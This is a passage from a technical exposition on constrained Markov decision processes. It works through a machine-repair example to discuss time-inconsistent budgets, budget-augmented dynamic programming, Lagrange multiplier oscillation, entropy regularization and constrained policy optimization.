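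probability of running fast = (5 − 7m)/12, normalized reward = 11/7 − m.

If the machine starts out broken with probability m = 1/5, the operator should run it fast with probability 0.3 when it is working. At m = 5/7 the operator must always run it slow, and above that no policy is feasible. The optimal speed for a working machine therefore depends on m, even though the operator can see that the machine is working.

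*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this effect with a single decision. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. In the left state, moving has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, while staying has a reward and cost of 0. In the right state, the only action has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The expected cost may not exceed 0, but the negative cost on the right can offset the cost of moving on the left. If the process starts on the left with probability β, the decision-maker can therefore move there with probability at most (1−β)/β, which is 2/3 for β = 0.6 and 0 for β = 1.

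### Committing and re-solving

Two operators start in the state Working with a budget of 5/7. One commits to running fast with probability 5/12. The other solves the problem again before every step, using the remaining budget. If the budget is b and the current step costs c, the budget at the next step is (b−c)/γ, because a cost at the next step has γ times the weight.

As long as the machine doesn't break, the second operator gets bolder.

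| Steps without a breakdown | Budget left | Probability of running fast after re-solving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.893 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1.116 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.395 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.744 | 1 |

Running fast forever has an expected cost of 10/7, or 1.429. The budget covers this after four steps. But if the machine breaks at the first step, the remaining budget is 0.893 and the repair costs 1, so the re-solver's problem is infeasible. The committed operator repairs the machine and continues as before.

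The committed operator's expected remaining cost is 5/7 from Working and 1 + 0.8 × 5/7 = 11/7 from Repair. The first step leads to Repair with probability 5/24, so the average over the two is

(5/24)(11/7) + (19/24)(5/7) = 0.893,

exactly the budget that the re-solver has left. The committed plan uses savings from the runs without a breakdown to pay for the runs with one. The re-solver has the same amount in both cases, which is too little after a breakdown and more than the original plan allows otherwise. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner would later want to abandon it, and a budget on an expectation creates such plans.

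A weaker form of Bellman's principle still holds. From any later state, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal among continuations that cost no more than it does, because substituting a better one would improve the whole plan. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, prove a result of this kind for long-run averages and give a formula for the limit that applies at the later state. For the contractor who goes to the machine or to a site without one, the overall limit of 1/6 becomes 1/3 at the machine. The paper also shows that the same multiplier remains valid in every state the plan can reach. The committed operator's multiplier on repair time therefore stays at 4, whereas the re-solver's falls to 0 after four lucky steps.

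Chong and colleagues concede that the adjusted limit can be absurd. In one of their examples, a person with a lottery ticket limits the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. If the ticket loses, the best plan leaves the person broke for an expected share of 0.2. If it wins, which happens with probability ε, the limit becomes 0.2 + 0.1/ε, or 10.2 when ε is 0.01. A share of time can't exceed 1, so the limit no longer restricts the winner, and the optimal policy is to squander everything.

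Applying the limit to every run prevents this, but it can leave no feasible policy. In Haviv's original example, the limit on the share of visits to bad states is 0.125, and half of all runs end in a region where that share is 0.2 whatever the decision-maker does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what a decision can affect, and so placing no limit on that region. This is reasonable when the limit is there to guide individual choices, but less so when a regulator caps the total number of accidents in a fleet, since unavoidable accidents count too. That cap applies to all runs together, so the operator should commit to the policy chosen at the start.

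### Carrying the budget in the state

Dynamic programming works again if the state includes the remaining budget. For a limit on the expected cost, the decision-maker must also choose how much budget to allow in each possible next state. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, attributes this idea to Chen and Blankenship (2004), in *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control*. With W(s,b) for the best unnormalized reward from state s with budget b, the recursion is

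W(s,b) = max { r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) W(s′,b′(s′)) }

subject to c(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) b′(s′) ≤ b,

where the maximum runs over the action a and the next budgets b′(s′). W(s,b) is minus infinity if no policy from s can keep its expected cost within b. In general, the decision-maker may also have to draw at random between two such choices and divide b between them.

For the machine, the solution is W(Working,b) = 5 + 4b for b up to 10/7, and W(Repair,b) = 4b for b between 1 and 15/7. With b = 5/7, the operator can run fast at once, allowing 1 in Repair and 0.786 in Working. The cost constraint holds, since 0.8 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.786) = 5/7, and the reward is

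3 + 0.8 × (½ × 4 + ½ × 8.143) = 7.857 = 55/7,

the same as for the linear program. This method gives up no reward but is expensive to compute, because the budget is a continuous variable and every action comes with one more number for each possible next state. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) uses a smaller version, in which the policy takes the current budget as an input and returns a single next budget with each action. For limits on certain measures of risk, *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a formula for the "risk-to-go", which makes the optimal policy time-consistent, and tests it on Haviv's example.

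The recursion is simpler if every run must stay within the budget. There is nothing to divide up, because the next budget is (b−c)/γ whatever the next state is:

W(s,b) = max_a { r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) W(s′, (b − c(s,a))/γ) }, with W(s,b) = −∞ for b < 0.

This is an ordinary MDP on the pairs (s,b), and Piunovskiy shows that, under the usual continuity and compactness conditions, some deterministic rule on these pairs is optimal. The best rule for the machine is to run fast when b is at least 0.8, which is the discounted cost of a breakdown at the next step, and to run slow otherwise. The operator starts slow, because the initial b, 5/7, is less than 0.8, and can run fast from the second step. The normalized reward is about 1.55, compared with 1.571 under the expected limit.

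The loss is small because the operator can wait until the budget can cover a breakdown. As with a zero budget, no policy would be feasible if running slow could also break the machine. Piunovskiy says that this often happens, and that limits on every run suit problems where the decision-maker chooses how much of a resource to spend. In one of his examples, a server can work faster at a cost of e per step, with a limit on the total. The only optimal rule is to work faster whenever the server is busy and at least e is left. In a discounted version with a limit on the expected cost, many policies are optimal.

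In practice, a program has to round b to a grid. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), which treats uncertain transition probabilities, discretizes the budget for this reason. With 1,000 states and 100 budget levels there are 100,000 state-budget pairs, and a second budget with 100 levels makes 10 million. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* works forward from the start and lists only the pairs that can occur. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the same division by γ to policies learned from recorded data, and lets the initial budget depend on the starting state.

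### A constraint at every later step

A rover must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but may be rocky, and crossing rocks causes 10 units of wheel damage. The rover's expected damage, calculated at the start, may not exceed 5. It starts with a 50% belief that A is rocky and has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports rocks, the expected damage in A rises to 8. The optimal policy still enters A, because the limit applies to the average over both possible reports. A report of no rocks would have lowered the expected damage to 2, and the two reports are equally likely, so the average is 5.

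Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". They require the expected future cost to stay within the remaining budget at every point the agent can reach. If the remaining budget is d and the step's expected cost, given what the agent has observed, is C, the budget after that step is (d−C)/γ. They prove that a deterministic policy is then optimal, and that Bellman's principle holds again if the state includes d.

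If the agent can see the state and costs are non-negative, the recursive constraint is the same as a limit on every run. The machine's operator would therefore follow the rule that waits until b reaches 0.8. In the cave, the recursive constraint is less strict than a limit on every run, because the rover can enter a tunnel that turns out to be rocky if the tunnel's expected damage was low enough.

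Ho and colleagues compared a near-optimal solver for the ordinary constraint, the same solver re-planning at every step, and their own algorithm. Each cell gives the mean reward and, in brackets, the share of runs in which the remaining budget became negative. The recursive constraint forbids such runs, so its zeros are expected.

| Problem | Commit at the start | Re-plan at every step | Recursive constraint |
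|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Larger cave | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |

Re-planning usually lost reward, and in most of the problems it still overran the budget. In the simplified cave, a rover that expects to re-plan would do better to choose tunnel B at the start and earn 10.

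The algorithm causes some of the reward loss seen under the recursive constraint. When Ho and colleagues set the budget too high to matter, their method reached a reward of 14.9 on the medium rock-sampling problem in 300 seconds, whereas a standard solver without budgets reached 23.9. Their algorithm also handles only one cost, and on some problems it may never stop.

### Bounds for a different start

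Solving the problem again for every possible start can take too long. *Sensitivity of constrained Markov decision processes* (Altman and Shwartz, 1991) analyses how optimal values and policies respond to changes in a model's parameters. Tercan and Ozay use this kind of analysis to derive three numerical bounds on the optimal reward from a new starting distribution.

The best of the three is the dual bound already used for a changed budget. The starting distribution, like the budgets, appears only in the objective of the dual program, so the old V and λ also give a bound for any new start μ₁:

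optimal reward from μ₁ ≤ (1−γ) Σ_s μ₁(s)V(s) + Σ_i λ_i d_i.

For the machine, V(Working) = 5, V(Repair) = 0 and λ = 4, so the bound is 0.2 × 5(1−m) + 4/7 = 11/7 − m. This equals the optimum for every m up to 5/7. For larger m no policy is feasible, but the bound is still finite (4/7 at m = 1), so the user has to check feasibility separately. This is easy for a given policy because its expected cost is linear in the starting distribution.

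The perturbation bound limits how far the solution of the linear program can move when its right-hand side changes. It is looser than the concavity bound but also gives a lower bound on the optimal reward. The concavity bound relies on the optimal reward being a concave function of the starting distribution, and it requires solving the problem for each starting state and for the uniform starting distribution. It cannot be computed for the machine, because the problem that starts in Repair has no solution.

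Tercan and Ozay tested the bounds on 100 random models with 100 states, and on a pendulum that a motor must hold upright, with limits on energy and on time under water. They solved each problem for a uniform starting distribution and then changed the distribution. The table gives the median gap between bound and optimum, as a percentage of the optimum. Distance, from 0 to 1, measures how much probability must move to turn one starting distribution into the other.

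| Model and bound | Distance 0.25–0.5 | Distance 0.5–0.75 | Distance 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, dual | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| Random, perturbation | 1.988 | 3.692 | 9.108 |
| Random, concavity | 9.006 | 18.703 | 61.241 |
| Pendulum, dual | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Pendulum, perturbation | 0.123 | 0.254 | 0.342 |

The dual bound is very tight, but these figures are medians, and in a random model the influence of the starting state probably fades within a few steps. A model with separate regions would be a harder test.

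A policy that is optimal for one starting distribution can fail for another, even when the bound on the new optimum is tight. For the pendulum, Tercan and Ozay computed optimal policies for starts near the top, starts near the bottom and a uniform start, and tried each on 100 random starting distributions. The policy for starts near the top stayed feasible and within 0.01 of the optimal reward on 33 of them, the one for the bottom on 1, and the one for the uniform start on 51. The dual bound certified 26, 1 and 51 of these cases, respectively, in 0.03 seconds, while re-solving every problem took about 16 minutes.

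The policy for starts near the top usually failed from other starts because it exceeded the energy limit. A pendulum that starts upright needs little force, so the policy can use a lot of force in positions the pendulum rarely reaches and still stay within the limit. From other starts, the pendulum is often in those positions, so the policy uses too much energy.

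## Recovering a policy from the multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary MDP, for which good software exists. But finding λ* and then training a policy on the single reward r − λ*c fails whenever the optimal policy has to randomize.

For the machine with γ = 0.8 and a repair budget of 1/7, the optimal multiplier λ* is 4, and every policy scores exactly 1 on the penalized reward r − 4c. A program that maximizes this reward can therefore return the optimal policy, which runs fast with probability 5/12, or "always fast", which uses twice the budget. At any other penalty, the only best policy is either "always fast" or "never fast".

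Szepesvári calls this mistake the "scalarization fallacy" in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The constrained optimum does maximize the penalized reward at λ*, but other policies can tie with it. There must be a tie if the constrained optimum has to randomize, because the penalized problem is an ordinary MDP and always has a deterministic optimal policy as well. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move with probability 1/3, every strategy breaks even, but only the uniform strategy still breaks even if the opponent changes strategy. Similarly, the machine's operator needs a policy whose Lagrangian doesn't fall when the price changes. The 5/12 policy uses the budget exactly, so its Lagrangian is 11/7 at every price. "Always fast" also has 11/7 at a price of 4, but only 4/7 at a price of 11.

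### What the multiplier does settle

The multiplier still narrows the choice of policy. In the example where the operator can replace or patch a broken part, with a single limit of 1/5 on the share of time in Repair, λ* is again 4. A policy's penalized reward is 1 minus twice the share of time it spends patching, so an optimal policy never patches. The only remaining choice is the speed, and the limit on Repair fixes its probability at 5/8.

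The same procedure works for any finite model with known transition probabilities. It takes V and λ* from the dual program, deletes every action with positive slack, and looks for an occupancy measure on the remaining actions that meets every budget and exhausts those with a positive multiplier. By complementary slackness, any such measure is optimal. Finding one is still a linear program, but typically only a few states have more than one action left. The procedure becomes unreliable when the slacks have to be estimated from experience, because ties can't be distinguished from near-ties.

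### Does one scalar reward always suffice?

The machine is also a counterexample to a simple reading of Sutton's reward hypothesis. In an ordinary MDP, a policy that randomizes between two actions in a state it visits is optimal only if both actions are optimal there. Any reward function on the machine's states and actions that makes the 5/12 policy optimal therefore makes "always fast" and "always slow" optimal too. So no scalar reward can single out the 5/12 policy, whether or not it has the form r − λc. Szepesvári concludes that CMDPs are not MDPs with the same states and actions, and that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints on values.

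A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it doesn't specify what the state must contain. If the state includes the remaining budget, an ordinary MDP can express a cost limit that holds on every run. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be captured by any reward function of the current state and action, and leaves history-dependent rewards as an open direction. But adding the remaining budget to the state is not quite enough for a limit on expected cost, because the decision-maker must also divide that budget among the possible next states.

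Another defence restricts the goals that the hypothesis covers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a reward of this kind can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy a fifth axiom as well as the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximizing expected utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that CMDPs can violate two of the four, independence and continuity.

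The machine violates both. Suppose the operator prefers any feasible policy to any infeasible one, and ranks feasible policies by reward.

- Independence requires that a preference for A over B survive when we mix each with the same third option. The operator prefers "always slow" to "always fast". After an even mix of each with "always slow", the first is still "always slow" and earns 1, while the second meets the budget and earns 11/7, so the preference reverses.
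- Continuity requires that, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mix of A and C be exactly as good as B. Let A be the 5/12 policy, B "always slow" and C "always fast". Any mix that includes C breaks the budget and ranks below B, while A alone ranks above B.

Someone who regards these axioms as requirements of rationality can say that the budget is at fault. This view has some force, because limits on expected cost also lead to plans that the planner later wants to abandon. But regulators and contracts impose such limits, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts can't be measured on a common scale. Szepesvári is right if the states and actions are fixed. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone should want a budget on expected cost.

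### Why the policy keeps switching

Many algorithms don't compute λ* in advance. They solve the penalized problem at the current λ, measure the cost C of the resulting policy, and set

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is a step size. For the machine, this makes the best response alternate between "always fast" and "always slow", as it did for the operator who had to keep to one speed. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 4, but the policy still jumps from one extreme to the other.

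With a budget of 1/14, "always fast" exceeds the budget by 3/14 and "always slow" leaves 1/14 unused, so the switching settles into a pattern of one λ update under "always fast" for every three under "always slow". The fast share of 1/4 is exactly the weight of "always fast" in the optimal mixture for that budget.

An algorithm can also move the policy gradually instead of jumping to the best response. Szepesvári simulated the simplest case, with one state and two actions. The first action costs 1, and a constraint requires its probability x to be at least 1/2. The solution is x = 1/2 with λ = 1. He updated x and λ by noiseless gradient steps and compared two choices of step size at update k.

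| Step size for x | Step size for λ | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| 1/k | 1/√k | x |
| 1/√k | 1/k | λ, while x keeps swinging between its extremes |

Only the variable with the smaller steps converges. If λ is updated quickly, it rises whenever x is below 1/2 and falls towards 0 whenever x is above 1/2, which pushes the slowly moving x back towards 1/2. Szepesvári notes that nearly all two-speed algorithms for CMDPs, including Vivek Borkar's from 2005, update λ slowly instead, so their policies aren't guaranteed to converge.

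Moving the policy slowly doesn't fully solve the problem either. Szepesvári found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying, and had not seen a full proof for his scheme. By a rough calculation, x still swings by about 0.1 after 10,000 updates and by 0.01 after 100 million. Near the solution, x and λ circle the point (1/2, 1), and the swings in x are about √(a/b) times those in λ, where a and b are the step sizes of x and λ. With his step sizes, this factor is k^(−1/4) after k updates, and the swings in λ settle at about 1 because λ can't fall below 0.

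### Averaging the occupancy measures

If the policies keep switching, one can average them. Let R_k and C_k be the reward and cost of the best response at λ_k, start from λ = 0, and let B be the largest possible value of |C − d|. The update gives λ_{k+1} ≥ λ_k + η(C_k − d), and adding this up over K updates gives

average cost ≤ d + λ_K/(ηK).

The multiplier stays bounded if some policy has slack, so the excess vanishes as K grows. For the reward, squaring the update gives

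λ_{k+1}² ≤ λ_k² + 2ηλ_k(C_k − d) + η²B².

By weak duality, R_k − λ_k(C_k − d) is at least the constrained optimum R*, so λ_k(C_k − d) is at most R_k − R*. Substituting this and adding up gives

average reward ≥ R* − ηB²/2.

For the machine with η = 1, the average reward falls short by at most 0.01. The first 28 updates all return "always fast", because λ takes that long to climb from 0 to 4. After 2,800 updates the average cost is still about 1% over the budget. Starting near λ = 4 avoids most of this delay.

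These inequalities concern average rewards and costs, so the policy that achieves those averages must have the average *occupancy measure*. For the machine, that is the 5/12 policy. Averaging the action probabilities instead would give a repair share of 1/6, which is over the budget.

In a small model, an algorithm can keep a running average of the occupancies, which takes one number per state-action pair. In a large model, it has to store every policy and draw one at random before the process starts. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* objects to the memory this requires and to the guarantee, which holds only on average over the draw.

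### Making the multiplier part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the switching happen while the system runs. In their example, an agent monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base R0. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each of the two available actions with probability 1/2 everywhere is optimal and gives each place a third of the time.

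No choice of multipliers makes this policy the unique best response. If both multipliers are below 1, the best response returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the best response is to stay in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so all policies tie.

The method trains a policy that takes both the state and λ as inputs and maximizes the penalized reward for every λ. Training draws λ at random and never updates it. When the agent runs, it follows the policy for a fixed number of steps, adjusts λ according to the cost it has just incurred, and repeats. λ therefore tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement.

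The guarantee is similar to the one for averaging, except that the average is taken over time within a single run. The long-run average costs meet their budgets with probability one, and the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. The theorem assumes that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget, that rewards and costs are bounded, and that the cost measured between updates is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. A variant in the paper's appendix replaces the last condition with a sufficiently long interval between updates.

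When the machine has a long-run repair budget of 1/6, λ* is 3. With η = 0.1, λ starting at 0 and an update every 10 steps, the operator runs the machine fast for about 1,800 steps before λ reaches 3. During that time, the machine spends about 300 more steps in Repair than the budget allows. After that, the machine spends about half its time in each mode, which gives the optimal average reward of 1.5. The early excess disappears from the long-run average, but with a discount factor of 0.8 those early steps would make up almost all of the discounted total. The method is therefore unsuited to discounted budgets unless the multiplier adjusts on a much shorter timescale than the discounting.

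In the monitoring example, the trained policy switched as soon as a multiplier crossed 1, and it spent a third of its time in R1 on average. An ordinary primal-dual method, which takes a gradient step on the policy after each update of λ, had to relearn the policy every time. In one case, it took about 8,000 rollouts to switch after the multiplier crossed 1, and the violations were larger in the meantime. In a bigger test, an agent on a continuous square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. That test had no reward to maximize, so it did not measure how much reward the method gives up.

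In their 2026 paper on state augmentation, Yu and colleagues extend the idea to an unknown model with an average-reward criterion. They add the accumulated violation z to the state, much like the remaining budget, and not the multiplier itself. The learner maximizes

r(s,a) + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where z′ is the violation after the step. The function Φ is zero for z ≤ 0, grows quadratically up to a threshold W, and then continues as a straight line with slope Λ. The slope of Φ at the current z plays the part of the multiplier. It rises from 0 to Λ as violations accumulate, and the cap keeps the reward of each step bounded. Over a run, the Φ terms cancel except the last, so the total is the original reward minus Φ at the final violation.

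The reward function on the enlarged state never changes, whereas each update of a multiplier changes the rewards and therefore the values the learner is trying to estimate. Avoiding these changes reduces the shortfall in reward and the total violation over T steps from order T^{2/3}, the best earlier rate for an efficient algorithm, to order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on √T for both quantities.

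The theorem assumes a weakly communicating model in which some stationary policy is optimal and has the same averages from every start. This excludes the two-state example with A and B, where no stationary policy is optimal. The learner must also be given the margin in Slater's condition and how much the optimal policy's values vary between states. The computation grows like T^{5/2}, where T is the number of steps. For the 32,000 steps of the experiment, T^{5/2} is about 2 × 10¹¹, before multiplying by the size of the model.

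### Adding an entropy term

All these difficulties come from ties. Adding τ times the entropy of the action choice to the reward at each step breaks the ties, because randomizing then increases the reward. Each λ then has exactly one best response, which chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where Q(s,a) is the value, including entropy, of taking a in s and continuing optimally.

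For the machine with γ = 0.8, the best response runs fast with the probability p that solves

ln p − 1.4 ln(1−p) = 0.4(4−λ)/τ.

The left side rises from minus infinity to plus infinity as p goes from 0 to 1, so every λ has one solution.

| Multiplier λ | p without entropy | p with τ = 0.1 | Repair share with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 4 | any | 0.44 | 0.150 |
| 4.03 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.143 |
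| 4.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.044 |

With the entropy term, finding the right multiplier and then training on the penalized reward recovers the 5/12 policy. That multiplier is now about 4.03, and the 5/12 policy is the best response to it.

The multiplier update also converges if its steps are small enough. With τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the distance from λ to 4.03 shrinks by about a quarter at each update near the solution. With τ = 0.01, the policy is ten times as sensitive to λ, so the same η overshoots and the switching returns. The operator would then need η below about 0.8 and a λ ten times as accurate.

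The entropy term causes no loss here because the budget fixes the machine's only free probability. In larger models, it also randomizes between actions that are not tied. For example, an operator who could patch or replace parts would sometimes patch, even though replacing is always better under the single limit on Repair. A smaller τ reduces the resulting loss but makes the policy more sensitive to λ.

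### When the last policy is good enough

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin, Chen and Vaswani) turns the entropy idea into an algorithm with a guarantee for its final policy. Each round starts from the previous policy, takes K steps to improve it for the current λ, and then updates λ. The update also shrinks λ slightly towards 0, which makes the best multiplier unique. After the last round, the algorithm solves the entropy-regularized problem at the final λ and returns the resulting policy.

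This algorithm updates λ slowly and the policy quickly, the arrangement that failed in Szepesvári's simulation. It works here because the best response is unique and a small change in λ changes it only slightly, so the policy can stay close to it. One policy step per round is enough if λ changes slowly enough.

The table gives the number of policy steps needed to come within order ε of the optimal reward while exceeding each budget by at most order ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column shows how much that number grows when ε halves.

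| Policy steps per update of λ | Total policy steps | Growth when ε halves |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve each problem accurately, without shrinking λ | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| Enough to solve each problem accurately | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| One | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| One, after solving the first problem accurately | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times |
| Two, after solving the first problem accurately | 1/ε^2.75 | 7 times |

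The theorems cover discounted models with finitely many states and actions and any number of budgets. They assume Slater's condition and, in the form given here, exact values for every policy. Unlike most earlier results, they don't require the process to start in every state with positive probability. That condition fails for the machine, which always starts in Working. The main earlier rate without it was 1/ε^10, for finite horizons.

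The constants hidden in these rates grow with 1/(1−γ) and as the slack in the budgets shrinks, so the rates do not predict running times. In the paper's experiments on small tabular problems, the method converged faster than five other methods and did not oscillate. For policies that depend on a limited set of features, the 1/ε^3.5 rate also requires the features to represent the value functions to within order ε⁴, or about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1. Because the final policy may still exceed the budgets by order ε, an operator with a firm limit has to solve the problem with a slightly tighter limit.

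## From operations research to deep safe reinforcement learning

The linear program needs every transition probability and one variable for each state-action pair. An engineer can't meet these requirements for a walking robot with an energy limit, because joint angles and speeds vary continuously and nobody can write down the probability of each next position. Since about 2000, researchers have kept the constrained problem but changed how they solve it. Each change made it possible to solve larger problems but lost some of the linear program's guarantees.

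### Learning without the transition probabilities

Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, removed the need to know the transition probabilities. The method keeps a table of states and handles long-run average costs. A critic estimates the value of each state, and an actor adjusts the action probabilities. After each transition, the critic moves its estimate a small step towards the value implied by the observed next state s′. Over many transitions, these steps average out to the sum Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a)V(s′), which dynamic programming would compute from the transition probabilities.

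The learner also has to find the multiplier λ, so it needs the slope of the dual function g(λ). By the envelope theorem of mathematical economics, this slope does not depend on how the best policy changes with λ, because a small change from the best policy has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian. The slope is therefore the unused budget, d − C. The learner only has to measure the cost, raise λ when the cost is over budget and lower it otherwise. Borkar's analysis uses several timescales, with λ changing so slowly that the rest of the algorithm can treat it as fixed.

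Primal-dual methods in deep safe reinforcement learning kept the Lagrangian and the dual problem but dropped the transition model and the linear program. They also lost the guarantee of finding an optimal randomized policy, because the multiplier λ can converge while the policy keeps switching between extreme policies.

Later methods replaced the table of state values by a formula with adjustable weights, so that similar states share what the learner finds out about any of them. *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation* (Bhatnagar, 2010) gave the first actor-critic method of this kind for problems with several constraints. It treats discounted costs, and *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2012) covers long-run averages.

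Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights of the policy itself. Krishnamurthy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the example of a wireless transmitter that switches to a lower data rate when the observed share of lost packets reaches a threshold θ. Solving the problem exactly is intractable in general because the transmitter never observes the true state of the channel, but simulation can tune θ.

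Tuning requires the gradient, the direction in which performance improves fastest. Estimating it by shifting each weight up and down in turn takes 2p simulations for p weights, or 20,000 for a network with 10,000 weights. Shifting all the weights at once, each up or down at random with equal probability, takes two simulations regardless of p, but the estimate is noisier. If the simulations are independent, halving the size of the shift, Δ, cuts the systematic error to a quarter and quadruples the variance.

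Krishnamurthy warns that methods that search over policy weights find, at best, a local stationary point. The linear program avoids this because it maximizes a linear function over a convex set of occupancy measures, so every local maximum is global. The constrained problem loses this convexity when it is written in terms of policy weights.

### Constrained policy optimization

Borkar's method and its successors give guarantees about the end result of learning, but a robot learning in a factory can also do damage during training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) aims to keep every intermediate policy close to satisfying the constraints, including policies computed by neural networks. It takes the discounted CMDP, with its starting distribution, from Altman's book, along with the result that stationary policies suffice.

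Their method, CPO, rests on an exact formula for the cost of a new policy π′ in terms of an old policy π. On the normalized scale it reads

C(π′) = C(π) + Σ_s x′(s) Σ_a π′(a|s) A(s,a).

Here x′(s) is the share of time the new policy spends in state s. The advantage A(s,a) is the extra discounted cost of taking action a in s once and then following π, compared with following π throughout. The learner can estimate A from runs of the old policy, but it would have to run the new policy to measure x′. CPO uses the old shares x(s) in place of x′(s), which gives an estimate that is correct to first order for small changes in the policy.

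In the machine example with γ = 0.8 and a repair budget of 1/7, suppose the operator starts with "always slow" and, for now, may change the policy by any amount. One fast step has a cost advantage of 0.8 × ½ × 1 = 0.4, so the estimated repair share is 0.4p when the operator chooses fast with probability p.

| Update | New probability of running fast | Estimated repair share | Actual repair share |
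|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3571 | 0.1429 | 0.1250 |
| 2 | 0.4155 | 0.1429 | 0.1425 |
| Constrained optimum | 0.4167 | | 0.1429 |

A third update matches the optimum to five decimal places. The policy never exceeds the budget or jumps between the two speeds, as it does when λ changes step by step.

The estimate errs on the safe side here because a machine that runs fast more often is in Working less often, so it has fewer chances to break. In some other models the estimate is too low. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 if it takes short cuts at two junctions, and it reaches the second junction only by taking the first short cut. Its old policy takes each short cut with probability 0.1 when it reaches the junction, for an expected cost of 0.01. For a policy that always takes both, the estimate is 0.19 and the true cost is 1. The estimate is so low because the old policy rarely reaches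 the second junction, so what happens there gets little weight. If the robot raises both probabilities only to 0.15, the estimate is 0.020 and the true cost is 0.0225.

CPO therefore limits each update to a trust region. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, may be at most δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the raw discounted cost after an update is then at most

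d + √(2δ) γε/(1−γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the extra term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the raw total can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. A version that subtracts a penalty for the divergence would satisfy the limits exactly, given exact expectations, but Achiam and colleagues expected its steps to be very small when γ is close to 1. The program they ran is an approximation to the one that has the exact guarantee.

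To solve each update, CPO approximates the reward and costs as linear functions and the divergence as a quadratic function around the current weights. The dual of this approximate problem has one unknown per budget plus one for the trust region, however many weights the network has. These unknowns are Lagrange multipliers, which CPO computes from scratch at each update and then discards. If the updates converge to a policy that uses its budget exactly, the reward gradient there equals the budget's multiplier times the cost gradient. For the machine, this multiplier is 0.8 rather than the λ* = 4 found earlier, because CPO's objective is on the normalized scale and its constraint is on the raw one.

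Three additions handle the errors. A line search shortens any step that violates the estimated constraints. If no step in the trust region can satisfy the limit, the update ignores the reward and only lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues also tightened the constraint by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its method, CPO, on simulated robots with up to 102 state variables. In one task a robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower strip, and in another it collects apples and avoids bombs. The comparison method updates a Lagrange multiplier during training, as Borkar's does, and uses the same trust region as CPO. CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit for the simplest robot and close to it for the others. The comparison method usually ended with a feasible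 policy but exceeded the limit during training. In the circle task with a four-legged "ant", it kept roughly to the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose too fast for the multiplier to keep up.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" also reports training the ant with fixed penalties. With a penalty of 1, costs were very large, and with a penalty of 5, the robot never learned to earn any reward. The machine with γ = 0.8 is just as sensitive to the penalty, since the best policy is "always fast" at 3 and "always slow" at 5. Most of these curves plot the tightened cost that the algorithm controls. In a separate test of the true cost, CPO was near the limit without the tightening and closer with it.

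### A multiplier inside the reward

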